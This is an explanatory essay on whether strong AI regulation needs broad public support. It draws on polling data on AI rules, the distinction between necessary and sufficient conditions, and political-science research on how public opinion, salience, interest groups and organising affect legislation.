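# Does strong AI regulation need broad public support?

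## What does it mean to say strong AI rules need public support?

Since 2024, the European Union and several American states have passed laws regulating the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these laws require a company to publish a safety plan and follow it. Many advocates want much stricter laws. They believe legislators will pass such laws, and officials will enforce them, only if large numbers of people want and push for them.

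The argument is about elections. In *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First predicts that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that politicians change their minds slowly, that AI companies and their allies already spend heavily on campaigns, and that few legislators will oppose that lobby unless their seats depend on it.

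Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, disagrees in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Leicht thinks the public already favours regulation, and that this unorganised agreement helped persuade 99 senators to strike out a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. The argument is that public support worked because nobody could say an interest group had manufactured it, and that a campaign to build a movement would let opponents say so. The example is a little awkward for this argument, because Leicht also credits the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn with channelling the feeling towards the Senate. Leicht accepts that public opinion matters. The disagreement is over whether somebody has to organise it before it affects policy, and what harm organising it would do.

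### Three versions of the claim

Legislators may need public support to pass strong rules (call this the passage version of the claim). Regulators may need it to enforce the rules against rich companies that don't want to comply (the enforcement version). Or the rules may need public support to survive, because a later government can repeal them and lobbyists can get them weakened by amendment (the durability version).

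A rule can do well on one count and badly on another. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* recounts how experts working inside government helped win an executive order on AI from President Biden in October 2023. President Trump later rescinded it. That fits the durability version, but only loosely, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature, while a statute is much harder to undo.

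One argument for the enforcement version is a comparison with speed limits. David Krueger, one of 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), warned that passing a law may not be enough if people do not regard it as legitimate. Most drivers expect everyone to speed a bit, and Krueger thinks the temptation to use AI for more and more things will also be very strong. The comparison suits rules for the millions of people who use AI better than rules for the few companies that build it, because a regulator can watch a dozen companies far more closely than the police can watch every driver.

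The word "need" suggests a necessary condition. *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, a handbook for researchers (Dul, 2026), defines this as a condition whose absence guarantees the absence of the outcome, whatever else is in place. For example, a student without a high school diploma does not get into university, however keen. A sufficient condition produces the outcome, while a contributing cause only makes it more likely. Dul put coffee in the last group when asked whether it was necessary for writing the book, saying that it only helps.

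Each of these claims requires a different test. A single strong rule that legislators passed while the public paid no attention would refute the claim that support is necessary for passage. (Dul also allows a looser kind of necessity, with exceptions, which would take several such rules to refute.) One popular, hard-fought bill that failed to pass would refute the claim that support is sufficient. No single case can settle whether support merely helps, so testing that claim requires comparing many bills to see whether those with public backing passed more often than similar bills without it.

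Evidence that public support is not sufficient for a law is easily mistaken for evidence that it is necessary. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction* cites marijuana, which remains illegal under federal law although majorities have favoured legalisation since 2013, and the Cuban embargo, which a plurality of Americans have wanted to end since 1999. Both cases show that agreement in polls is not sufficient to change the law, but neither shows that it is necessary. The essay's third case, asbestos, arguably suggests that it is not necessary. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency full authority over asbestos in 2016, and the agency banned the chrysotile form in 2024, decades late, even though many Americans believed a ban already existed and so had no reason to press for one.

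A regulator that took on a large AI developer and won with little public attention would be evidence against the enforcement version. A strong rule that survived changes of government and a serious lobbying effort without voters defending it would be evidence against the durability version.

Most advocates probably mean something weaker than strict necessity. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) sets out one weaker relation, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition. It is a necessary part of one combination of factors that is enough to produce a result, though other combinations would also be enough. For example, public anger, a ready-made bill and a willing governor might together produce a strong AI rule, and the bill and the governor might fail without the anger. A quiet agreement among experts, officials and companies might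 also produce a strong rule.

### Support, salience and mobilisation

In its weakest sense, support means agreeing with a rule when a pollster describes it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, and so how likely it is to affect their vote. Mobilisation turns opinion into organised action, such as calls to legislators, protests, ballot measures and votes. Public buy-in is informed support that people would act on.

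A bill with less public support can be riskier for a representative to oppose if more voters would decide their vote on it. Suppose a representative won her last election by 52,500 votes to 47,500, in a district of 100,000 voters, and now faces two bills. Bill A has 75% support, but only 2% of voters would decide their vote on it. Bill B has 40% support, and 15% would decide their vote on it. If she opposes Bill A, and all 2,000 of those voters had backed her and switch to her rival, she still wins by 50,500 to 49,500. If she opposes Bill B and loses 15,000 voters in the same way, she loses the election by 62,500 to 37,500.

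Mobilisation could change this without winning Bill A a single new supporter. A campaign that raised its 2% to 3% would cost her the seat. (The sum leaves out voters who would punish her for saying yes, and donors who would pay for her rival's advertisements. Real bills usually have both.)

Broad public support was not enough to extend background checks on US gun buyers in April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Around nine in ten Americans favoured the checks, and a majority of senators voted for the bill, but it fell short of the 60 votes it needed. VoxEU's *Guns and votes* (2013) attributes the result to how strongly each side cared, since a minority of gun owners would vote on the issue alone and most supporters of the checks would not. Senate votes from 1993 to 2010 support this explanation. In the last two years before re-election, the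 probability that a Democratic senator voted with the gun lobby rose by between 15.3% and 18.9%. Senators who were retiring or held very safe seats showed no such shift, and campaign money did not account for it.

A minority with intense views can also push towards regulation. In a later paper, *The tyranny of the single-minded*, Bouton, Conconi and colleagues found that Republican senators were more likely to vote for environmental protection as re-election approached. So a strong AI rule might need fewer supporters than "broad public support" suggests, if they care enough.

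Measuring how much people care is hard. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers, describes two common methods. Pollsters can ask people to name the country's most important problem, but the answers reflect both how much a person cares and how bad the problem looks. They can also ask how important each issue is to the respondent, but respondents can call every issue very important. In the invented district, a pollster could find the 75% and the 40% fairly easily, but estimates of the 2% and the 15%, which decide the election, would be doubtful.

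### What makes an AI rule strong

Most advocates of strong AI rules consider a rule strong if it places binding duties on developers, provides for independent checks, carries real penalties, and has an enforcer with staff and money. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) covers the same ground in a much longer scoring scheme, and keeps the points separate because a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

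Binding duties are legal requirements rather than advice. Prabhakar and colleagues would give the EU's AI Act a 5 on a five-point scale of legal force, and Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance a 2.

Independent checks matter because a company that audits itself can decide how thorough to be. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes this objection to internal audits, which depend on the goodwill of the organisation that runs them. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers (Dunne, 2026). Those audits confirm "procedural compliance", according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. They show that a company followed the required procedures, but they don't establish that its models are safe.

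How much a penalty matters depends on who pays it. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation and covers large developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The maximum fine for one violation is therefore at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The EU's ceiling for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and public disclosure and has no penalties for private companies.

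The enforcer is the easiest part to overlook. A legislature can create a duty without making anyone responsible for enforcing it, or set up an office and give it too little money or staff. Prabhakar and colleagues look for a clear mandate, expert staff and stable funding. Auditors need oversight too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit them and fine those who seriously break its standards. Even a rule that passes all four tests on paper may fail in practice, and Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not estimate enforcement or results.

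### Models, data centres and American lawmaking

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations in California and New York, and 10²⁵ for the EU's heaviest duties. Only a handful of companies can afford to train models at that scale.

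Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are buildings full of computer chips. Most people will only ever see a frontier model through a chat window, but data centres have neighbours, use a very large amount of electricity and usually need local permission. Some opponents call for a data centre moratorium, a temporary legal pause on approving or building them.

American voters influence AI law mostly through the officials they elect. A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, where 41 of the 100 members can block most bills because ending debate takes 60 votes. The president may then sign the bill or veto it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. State bills follow a similar path, with the governor signing or vetoing them. California's governor vetoed a far-reaching bill on frontier AI in 2024, and New York's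 approved one in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, as IAPP's *The new frontier* describes. Some states also let citizens draft a law, collect signatures and put it straight on the ballot.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by August 2026, though members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). The states have filled part of the gap, so much of the debate is about preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. A House draft in June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft that September would also have overridden state laws, but it would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill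 would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Preemption can therefore remove strong state rules or replace weak ones with stronger federal rules. After the midterm elections of November 2026, Smith expected the patchwork of state laws to continue but thought a federal standard possible (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

### The AI safety community and its experts

Much of the pressure for strong rules comes from the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, advocates and funders mainly concerned with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Many of them worry about existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future.

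For years this community deliberately left the public out because its members feared that publicity would start a race to build the systems they worried about. Transformer considers that fear reasonable, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, *Superintelligence*, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. According to McLean, most members also long regarded policy as a dead end and hoped to solve the technical problems themselves, then persuade whoever built the first human-level AI to use their solutions.

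When they did turn to policy, they worked as advisers, officials and think-tank researchers, an approach they call the "inside game". It produced results in 2023 and 2024. Besides the Biden order, Transformer credits it with testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and with Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired staff from leading AI companies to test those companies' models.

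Some insiders already had doubts. Of the 17 experts McLean interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024, eight called the field too insular and three said it had underrated the public and policy. These are minimum counts, because McLean did not raise every topic with every person. The sample was also small and informal, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field.

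MIRI itself has since turned to the public. Its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices in Berkeley. The next month Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended.

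## What do people want from AI rules, and how much do they care?

In polls, most Americans in both parties want the government to regulate AI, and most still do when told that rules would slow development. Far fewer rank AI among the issues most important to their vote.

### How many people want rules

In 2025 Gallup surveyed American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security. Almost all (97%) agreed that rules should govern AI safety and security (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). They agreed much less about who should write the rules: 54% wanted the government to write them, 53% wanted companies to write a shared set together, and 16% would let each company write its own. Most (72%) wanted independent experts to evaluate AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to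 do so and 37% wanted the companies themselves to.

More recent polls covered specific powers. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults polled in July 2026 backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. The same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. These measures are close to what advocates of strong rules ask for. People also seem to want regulation soon. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 40% of registered voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% called it very urgent.

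Support is lower when the question is which level of government should act. In December 2025, 57% of Americans thought states should be able to pass their own AI laws and 24% disagreed, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* (2026). In a survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, half would let states act until Congress does, another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar them from regulating AI. Both organisations are advocacy groups, but the drop from 89% to 57% probably has more to do with the subject. Most people can form a view on safety testing fairly quickly, but the division of power between Congress and the states is more obscure, and 19% of respondents in the December poll took neither side.

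### What happens when the question names a cost

Gallup asked people to choose whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Overall, 80% chose rules, 9% chose speed, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall found that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats chose rules. The wording probably raised support for rules a little, because "maintain" suggests that the country already has such rules, and some people may have chosen that option for the data security alone.

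The newest poll on this trade-off had a similar result. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Many of those people may not have seen slower development as a sacrifice, because they may already have thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults in the same week. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of them thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

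The risk of falling behind China is a harder test of support for AI rules, since 79% of Gallup's respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That question only implied that caution might mean losing the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the polling firm Change Research made the trade-off explicit to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority still chose stricter rules. Republicans were more reluctant than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm had found a year earlier that most voters also wanted to keep the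 lead, so they weren't indifferent to losing it.

None of these questions included a monetary cost. A voter who accepts slower progress in general might still object to a higher bill or a lost job in their own town.

### Which harms worry people most

In the September survey that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers. About half thought promoting innovation was that important, and slightly fewer thought so about competing with China. Concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the previous year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

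People also expect more everyday harms. In the December 2025 survey for The Tech Oversight Project, 69% expected AI to reduce or eliminate job opportunities, 63% expected it to expose young people to harmful content online, and 51% expected it to undermine civil discourse.

When a pollster raised AI as a potential threat to human survival, 73% of adults said they were concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. The timing may have raised the 73%. Nine days before the interviews began, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described fears of AI suddenly becoming visible after public warnings about its potentially disastrous capabilities.

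It is less clear how many people would raise extinction themselves. In a German government survey from June 2023, people who saw AI as a risk explained why in their own words. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) groups their answers into five themes, none specifically about extinction: jobs, loss of control, misuse and weak regulation, data and misinformation, and uncertainty about the effects on society.

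People who worry about catastrophe don't always want development stopped. Just over a month after the Quinnipiac poll, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That share looks a good deal smaller than the 86% who wanted safety standards, so many people probably want the standards but would let the companies carry on.

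### Where AI ranks among voters' issues

In a second AP-NORC survey, 35% of Americans named AI among the most important issues for their vote in the November 2026 midterm elections, while 85% named the economy and 84% the cost of living. EconoTimes reports these figures from the poll of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October.

The 35% figure makes AI look more decisive than it was, because people could name several issues. The shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the war with Iran and AI add up to 337%, so people named more than three of the five on average. Only 15% left out the economy, so at least four in seven of those who named AI also named the economy.

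Other pollsters asked stricter questions. Between 1 and 19 October, Gallup asked registered voters to rate each issue separately. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that half called the economy extremely important to their vote, half said the same of health care, and 30% said so of data-centre construction. The strictest version asks people to name the single most important issue in their own words. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 2,000 registered voters to do this in November 2025, and 41% named the economy while only 6% named health care. AI was not among the categories it reported, though a few people may have named it.

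| Issue | Among the most important for their vote (October 2026) | Extremely important to their vote (October 2026) | Most important issue, in their own words (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 85% | 50% | 41% |
| Health care | 69% | 50% | 6% |
| War with Iran | 64% | 47% | – |
| AI | 35% | 30% (data-centre construction only) | Not reported |

Health care drops from 69% on the loosest question to 6% on the strictest, though the two polls were almost a year apart. If AI dropped in the same proportion, its 35% would become 3%. This is only a rough guess, but in the invented district, 3% of voters switching sides was enough to unseat a representative who had won by five points.

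Those voters would need a candidate to switch to. A voter who cares a great deal about AI but sees no difference between the parties on it has no obvious way to vote on the issue. In July 2026, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In a New York Times/Siena poll that September, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more with AI and 40% trusted Democrats more, a gap that Rothschild notes is within the margin of error.

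AI seems to be rising quickly as an issue. City Journal, the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine, cites a 2026 survey by the left-leaning firm Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to voters had grown faster than that of dozens of other issues, including the cost of living. But an issue that starts near the bottom can rise fastest and still rank low. In spring 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, compared with 93% for the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Legislators can only respond to pressure they notice or expect, so the staff's low estimate might matter as much as what voters think.

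### Preferences in seven countries

People outside the United States also want rules for AI. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They asked how strongly people agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, and country averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China, with the United States at 5.40.

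They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Each person judged nine pairs, covering AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

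People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap understates the preference for safety, because in roughly 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. Without those pairs, the split works out to about 60% to 40%. That is still much closer than Gallup's 80% to 9%, perhaps because both options here were forms of regulation, so people could choose innovation without giving up rules.

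The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. International rules were more popular than national ones in every country except China, which preferred national rules, and the United States, which had no clear preference. The US result may discourage advocates who hope that Americans will press for an AI treaty.

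Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. The first group had an 8.5-point weaker preference for safety but an 8.6-point stronger preference for government authority. Legislators and their staff mostly belong to the first group, so they may care somewhat less about safety than the people they represent, though this comparison was exploratory.

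### How beliefs about risk and regulation fit together

People who see AI as risky are more likely to want it regulated. In the seven countries, left-right ideology, trust in government and trust in technology firms made no clear difference to general support for regulation. But people who trusted their government more had a stronger preference for putting government, rather than companies, in charge.

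For the German survey, Cremaschi and colleagues analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was the strongest predictor of what people thought of the EU's AI rules, which were then still a proposal. Among those who strongly agreed that they had this fear, 48% thought the rules were too weak, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

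Views on the EU's rules predicted whether people wanted legal requirements for AI, with 93% of those who found the rules too weak wanting such requirements, compared with 73% of those who found the rules too strict. So most people who objected to the EU's rules as too strict still wanted some AI law, and they count as supporters when a survey asks about regulation in general. Political differences were smaller, with 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters wanting legal requirements.

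The network does not show what causes what. Fear of losing control might lead people to want tougher rules, or people who distrust the technology for other reasons might give the worried answer to both questions.

### Why a poll can overstate support

Some people agree with almost any statement in a poll because agreeing is polite and takes little thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It may have raised the 5.28 in the seven-country study, where the question was "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" When people in that study rated proposals one at a time, even the less popular features, such as letting technology firms develop the rules, scored above the midpoint. Lundgren and Tallberg take this as a sign of broad support for regulation, but a habit of approving every proposal would produce the same scores. Nobody can agree with both sides of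 a forced choice, so Gallup's 80% is stronger evidence than Verasight's 89%.

Other people barely read the question. About 39% of respondents in the seven countries failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. The proposal shown first also won 55.8% of the time, whatever it contained. Neither problem undermines the main result, because the researchers balanced the order of the proposals, and the preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. But order could still bias a poll that always lists its options in the same order.

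Many people also give opinions on things they know little about. Only 23% of the Germans had heard of the EU's AI rules, yet about 92% judged whether they were too strict, too weak or about right, so many must have formed that opinion during the phone call. Such opinions can change easily, though not necessarily towards opposing regulation. In the seven-country study, people who correctly answered three factual questions about AI supported regulation more than the rest.

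Poll questions also rarely include the arguments that opponents would make against a real bill, such as the claim that it mainly benefits AI companies. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought that regulations drafted by the industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly to protect the public. An opponent who could link a bill to the AI companies might turn many supporters of regulation against it.

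## How often does public support turn into law?

American state policies match what most residents want only about half the time. The best-known measurement is *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips. They checked whether each state's law agreed with the majority of its residents on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, education, health care and law enforcement.

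The hard part was finding out what the residents thought. Most polls are national, and one that reaches 1,500 Americans might include two or three people from Wyoming. Lax and Phillips used multilevel regression and poststratification, a method that estimates how opinion varies between demographic groups and between states, then uses census figures to work out the likely level of support in each state. Suppose that in an invented state, 70% of people under 45 support a policy and 45% of older people do. If the younger group makes up 40% of adults, overall support is 55% (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 45). If the state has the policy, it matches the majority, and if it doesn't, it fails to. (The real estimates used many more groups.)

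Lax and Phillips found that states were much more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, even though policy matched the majority only half the time, as a coin toss would. To see how both can be true, suppose 30% of states with 55% support for a policy adopt it, and 60% of states with 75% support do. The chance of adoption doubles with 20 more points of support, but if there are equally many states of each kind, only 45% of them match their majorities.

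Policies matched opinion more often on salient issues. This is consistent with legislators paying more attention when voters are watching, but a comparison across issues can't establish that explanation, because the press may also cover an issue more once legislators start to act on it.

Later studies of specific policies also found a match about half the time, according to Matsusaka (2025). The figure is higher for legislators' individual votes. In a draft of the same work, Matsusaka (2024) compared 4,094 votes by legislators on 32 laws with majority opinion in their districts, and 66% matched. This was possible because the laws came from nine states where citizens can collect signatures to force a public vote on a new law. But legislators had already passed all 32 laws, so the sample leaves out popular bills that never passed, which are the ones that matter most to advocates of AI rules.

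### Whose opinions count

A law can match majority opinion because legislators listened to ordinary voters, or because rich people and organised groups happened to want the same thing. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to separate these explanations in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th income percentile, recorded major interest groups' positions, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

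Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted government policy when considered separately. When they put all three into one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for average citizens, which is indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. If that is right, support from average citizens would do little to bring about AI rules unless affluent citizens or interest groups also wanted them.

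Critics have found serious problems with this conclusion. In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) looked at the 185 questions on which middle-income and affluent Americans took opposite sides. The middle got its way 47% of the time, so the two groups did about equally well. But some of the middle's success came from inaction, which doesn't help people who want a new law. Middle-income people were more likely to prefer the status quo, and most proposals fail anyway.

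Bashir also ran a simulation suggesting that the model could easily miss a large influence of average citizens. This is weaker evidence because the simulation kept only about 5% of the datasets it generated, and in those the estimated influence of average citizens was already unusually small.

Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University and the polling firm Verasight, has a different objection. To find out who wins when income groups disagree, Gilens had also studied only those policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that this choice produced Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears within each of several groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. Four invented policies show how this works.

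| Policy | Who likes it more | Support among poor people | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rich people | 20% | 38% |
| B | Rich people | 40% | 46% |
| C | Poor people | 60% | 34% |
| D | Poor people | 80% | 42% |

From A to B, 20 more points of support among poor people add eight points to the chance of passing, and the same is true from C to D. But a straight line fitted to all four policies is flat, because policies that rich people like more have a better chance of passing at any given level of support among poor people. An analyst who pooled the four would conclude that poor people's opinions made no difference. Enns found this pattern in Gilens's data, and the same method would also imply that women's and Democrats' opinions made no difference to federal policy for two decades.

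This doesn't prove that politicians listen to poor people. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly support and oppose the same policies (the correlation in Gilens's data is 0.94), so it is very hard to tell whose opinion made the difference. The results of the model with the 0.03 coefficient also depend heavily on an estimate of polling error that Enns thinks is too high.

Enns therefore analysed the public as a whole, alongside interest groups. The odds of adoption were about 22 times as high for the most popular proposal as for the least popular, and about 11 times as high with the strongest business support as with the strongest business opposition. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so the public seems to matter at least roughly as much as business.

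Andrew Gelman (2026), a statistician who questioned Enns about the paper, doubted that it changes the political conclusion much, since rich people still seem to have far more influence than everyone else. Enns agreed that this is likely true of the very richest people, but their influence can't be measured with these data. A family at the 90th percentile earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how much influence the owners of AI companies have.

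It is also unclear how much the gap between the middle and the affluent matters in practice. Gilens concluded in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that affluent people were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that this difference came from about 5% of the policies, and that equal treatment would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

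The strong bias towards doing nothing affects both middle-income and affluent Americans. Bashir reports that when at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, it happened within four years 47% of the time. For affluent Americans the figure was 52%. When neither group favoured a change, it still happened 23% of the time. Very high support among middle-income Americans therefore roughly doubles the chance of a new policy, but leaves it slightly below half. AI safety rules have about that much support in Gallup's poll, but their chances may be lower, because it is easier to agree with rules in general than with a particular bill.

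### Why a few companies can outweigh millions of people

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, offers an explanation for why popular causes lose. Suppose an AI safety law would be worth $5 a year to each of 100 million people and would cost each of five AI companies $40 million a year. The public would gain $500 million a year and the companies would lose $200 million. But no member of the public has a financial reason to spend more than $5 a year campaigning for the law, and everyone would benefit from it whether they campaigned or not. A company that defeated the law by spending $10 million would be $30 million better off in the first year.

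*Collective action* (Olson 2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, describes two ways for a group to overcome this problem. The group can be small enough for its members to bargain with one another, as a handful of large companies can. Or it can use selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. A union can make membership a condition of employment, and a doctors' association can offer its members insurance and referrals. Consumers, taxpayers and unemployed people mostly have no such incentives, and Olson pointed out that most consumers don't belong to a consumer organisation in any major country.

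Taken literally, the theory predicts far less activism than occurs, since millions of people have joined protests that it implies are irrational. Ostrom recounts that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell, two sociologists, argue that a large group can have an advantage because it contains more people who are willing to bear the burden of acting. For example, organisers who need a minimum number of students for a demonstration are more likely to find them at a large university than at a small one. Black Americans and women have built far larger movements than small groups such as Armenian Americans. A campaign for AI rules might therefore succeed with a small fraction of the public, if organisers can find those people.

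The political scientist James Q. Wilson used the same idea to classify policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many, as DeLong (1982) describes in *Models of Regulation*. The examples in the table come from a Stanford teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| | Many people benefit | A few benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) | Client politics (river and harbour projects) |
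| **A few pay** | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) |

Strong AI rules mostly fall under what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, because a few companies would pay for them and the public would benefit. Wilson thought such laws could pass when a skilled advocate used a scandal or crisis to stir up existing public feeling. American environmental laws fit this description. Clean air benefits everyone a little but is expensive for a small number of companies, so Olson's theory predicts weak laws. Yet in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day, Congress passed the demanding Clean Air Act.

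One objection to Wilson's scheme is especially relevant to AI. Peter Schuck, a legal scholar whose review DeLong cites, asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. AI companies argue that strict rules would slow progress that benefits everyone, and a voter who believes them would class the same bill as majoritarian politics. Much of the argument over an AI bill is therefore likely to be about who would bear its costs.

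Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines how salience, the attention voters pay to an issue, affects policy. Culpepper compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands changed their rules on corporate takeovers, a subject that matters to managers but interests almost no one else. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians deferred to them because they knew more about the subject, and journalists often relied on them too. Voters were not paying enough attention to reward a politician who opposed the managers.

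Expertise and private access help business less when an issue becomes salient, because politicians can then lose votes by giving way to business and win votes by opposing it. Culpepper's argument requires only that voters care enough for politicians to expect them to notice the result, even if they do not understand takeover law. If that is right, AI companies should do better while the debate is about computing thresholds and audit standards than when it is about something voters already worry about.

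But a law can be weak even when voters care a lot about the issue. Politicians can respond to public anger with a rule that sounds tough, and companies can weaken its details once voters have stopped paying attention.

### Do calls and protests change what legislators do?

Comparisons between issues can't show whether organising changes votes, because people may organise around causes that were already winning. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole avoided this problem in *Call Your Legislator* (2015) by running an experiment during a real campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. They randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents supporting the bill. The calls raised the probability that a legislator voted for it by about 12 percentage points.

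That is a large effect for something as cheap as a phone call, and because assignment was random, it probably doesn't just reflect which legislators were already sympathetic. However, Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the estimate is imprecise. Also, no rich industry fought the bill. Legislators who hear from both constituents and major donors might respond less to constituents' calls, or the donors could pay for calls of their own.

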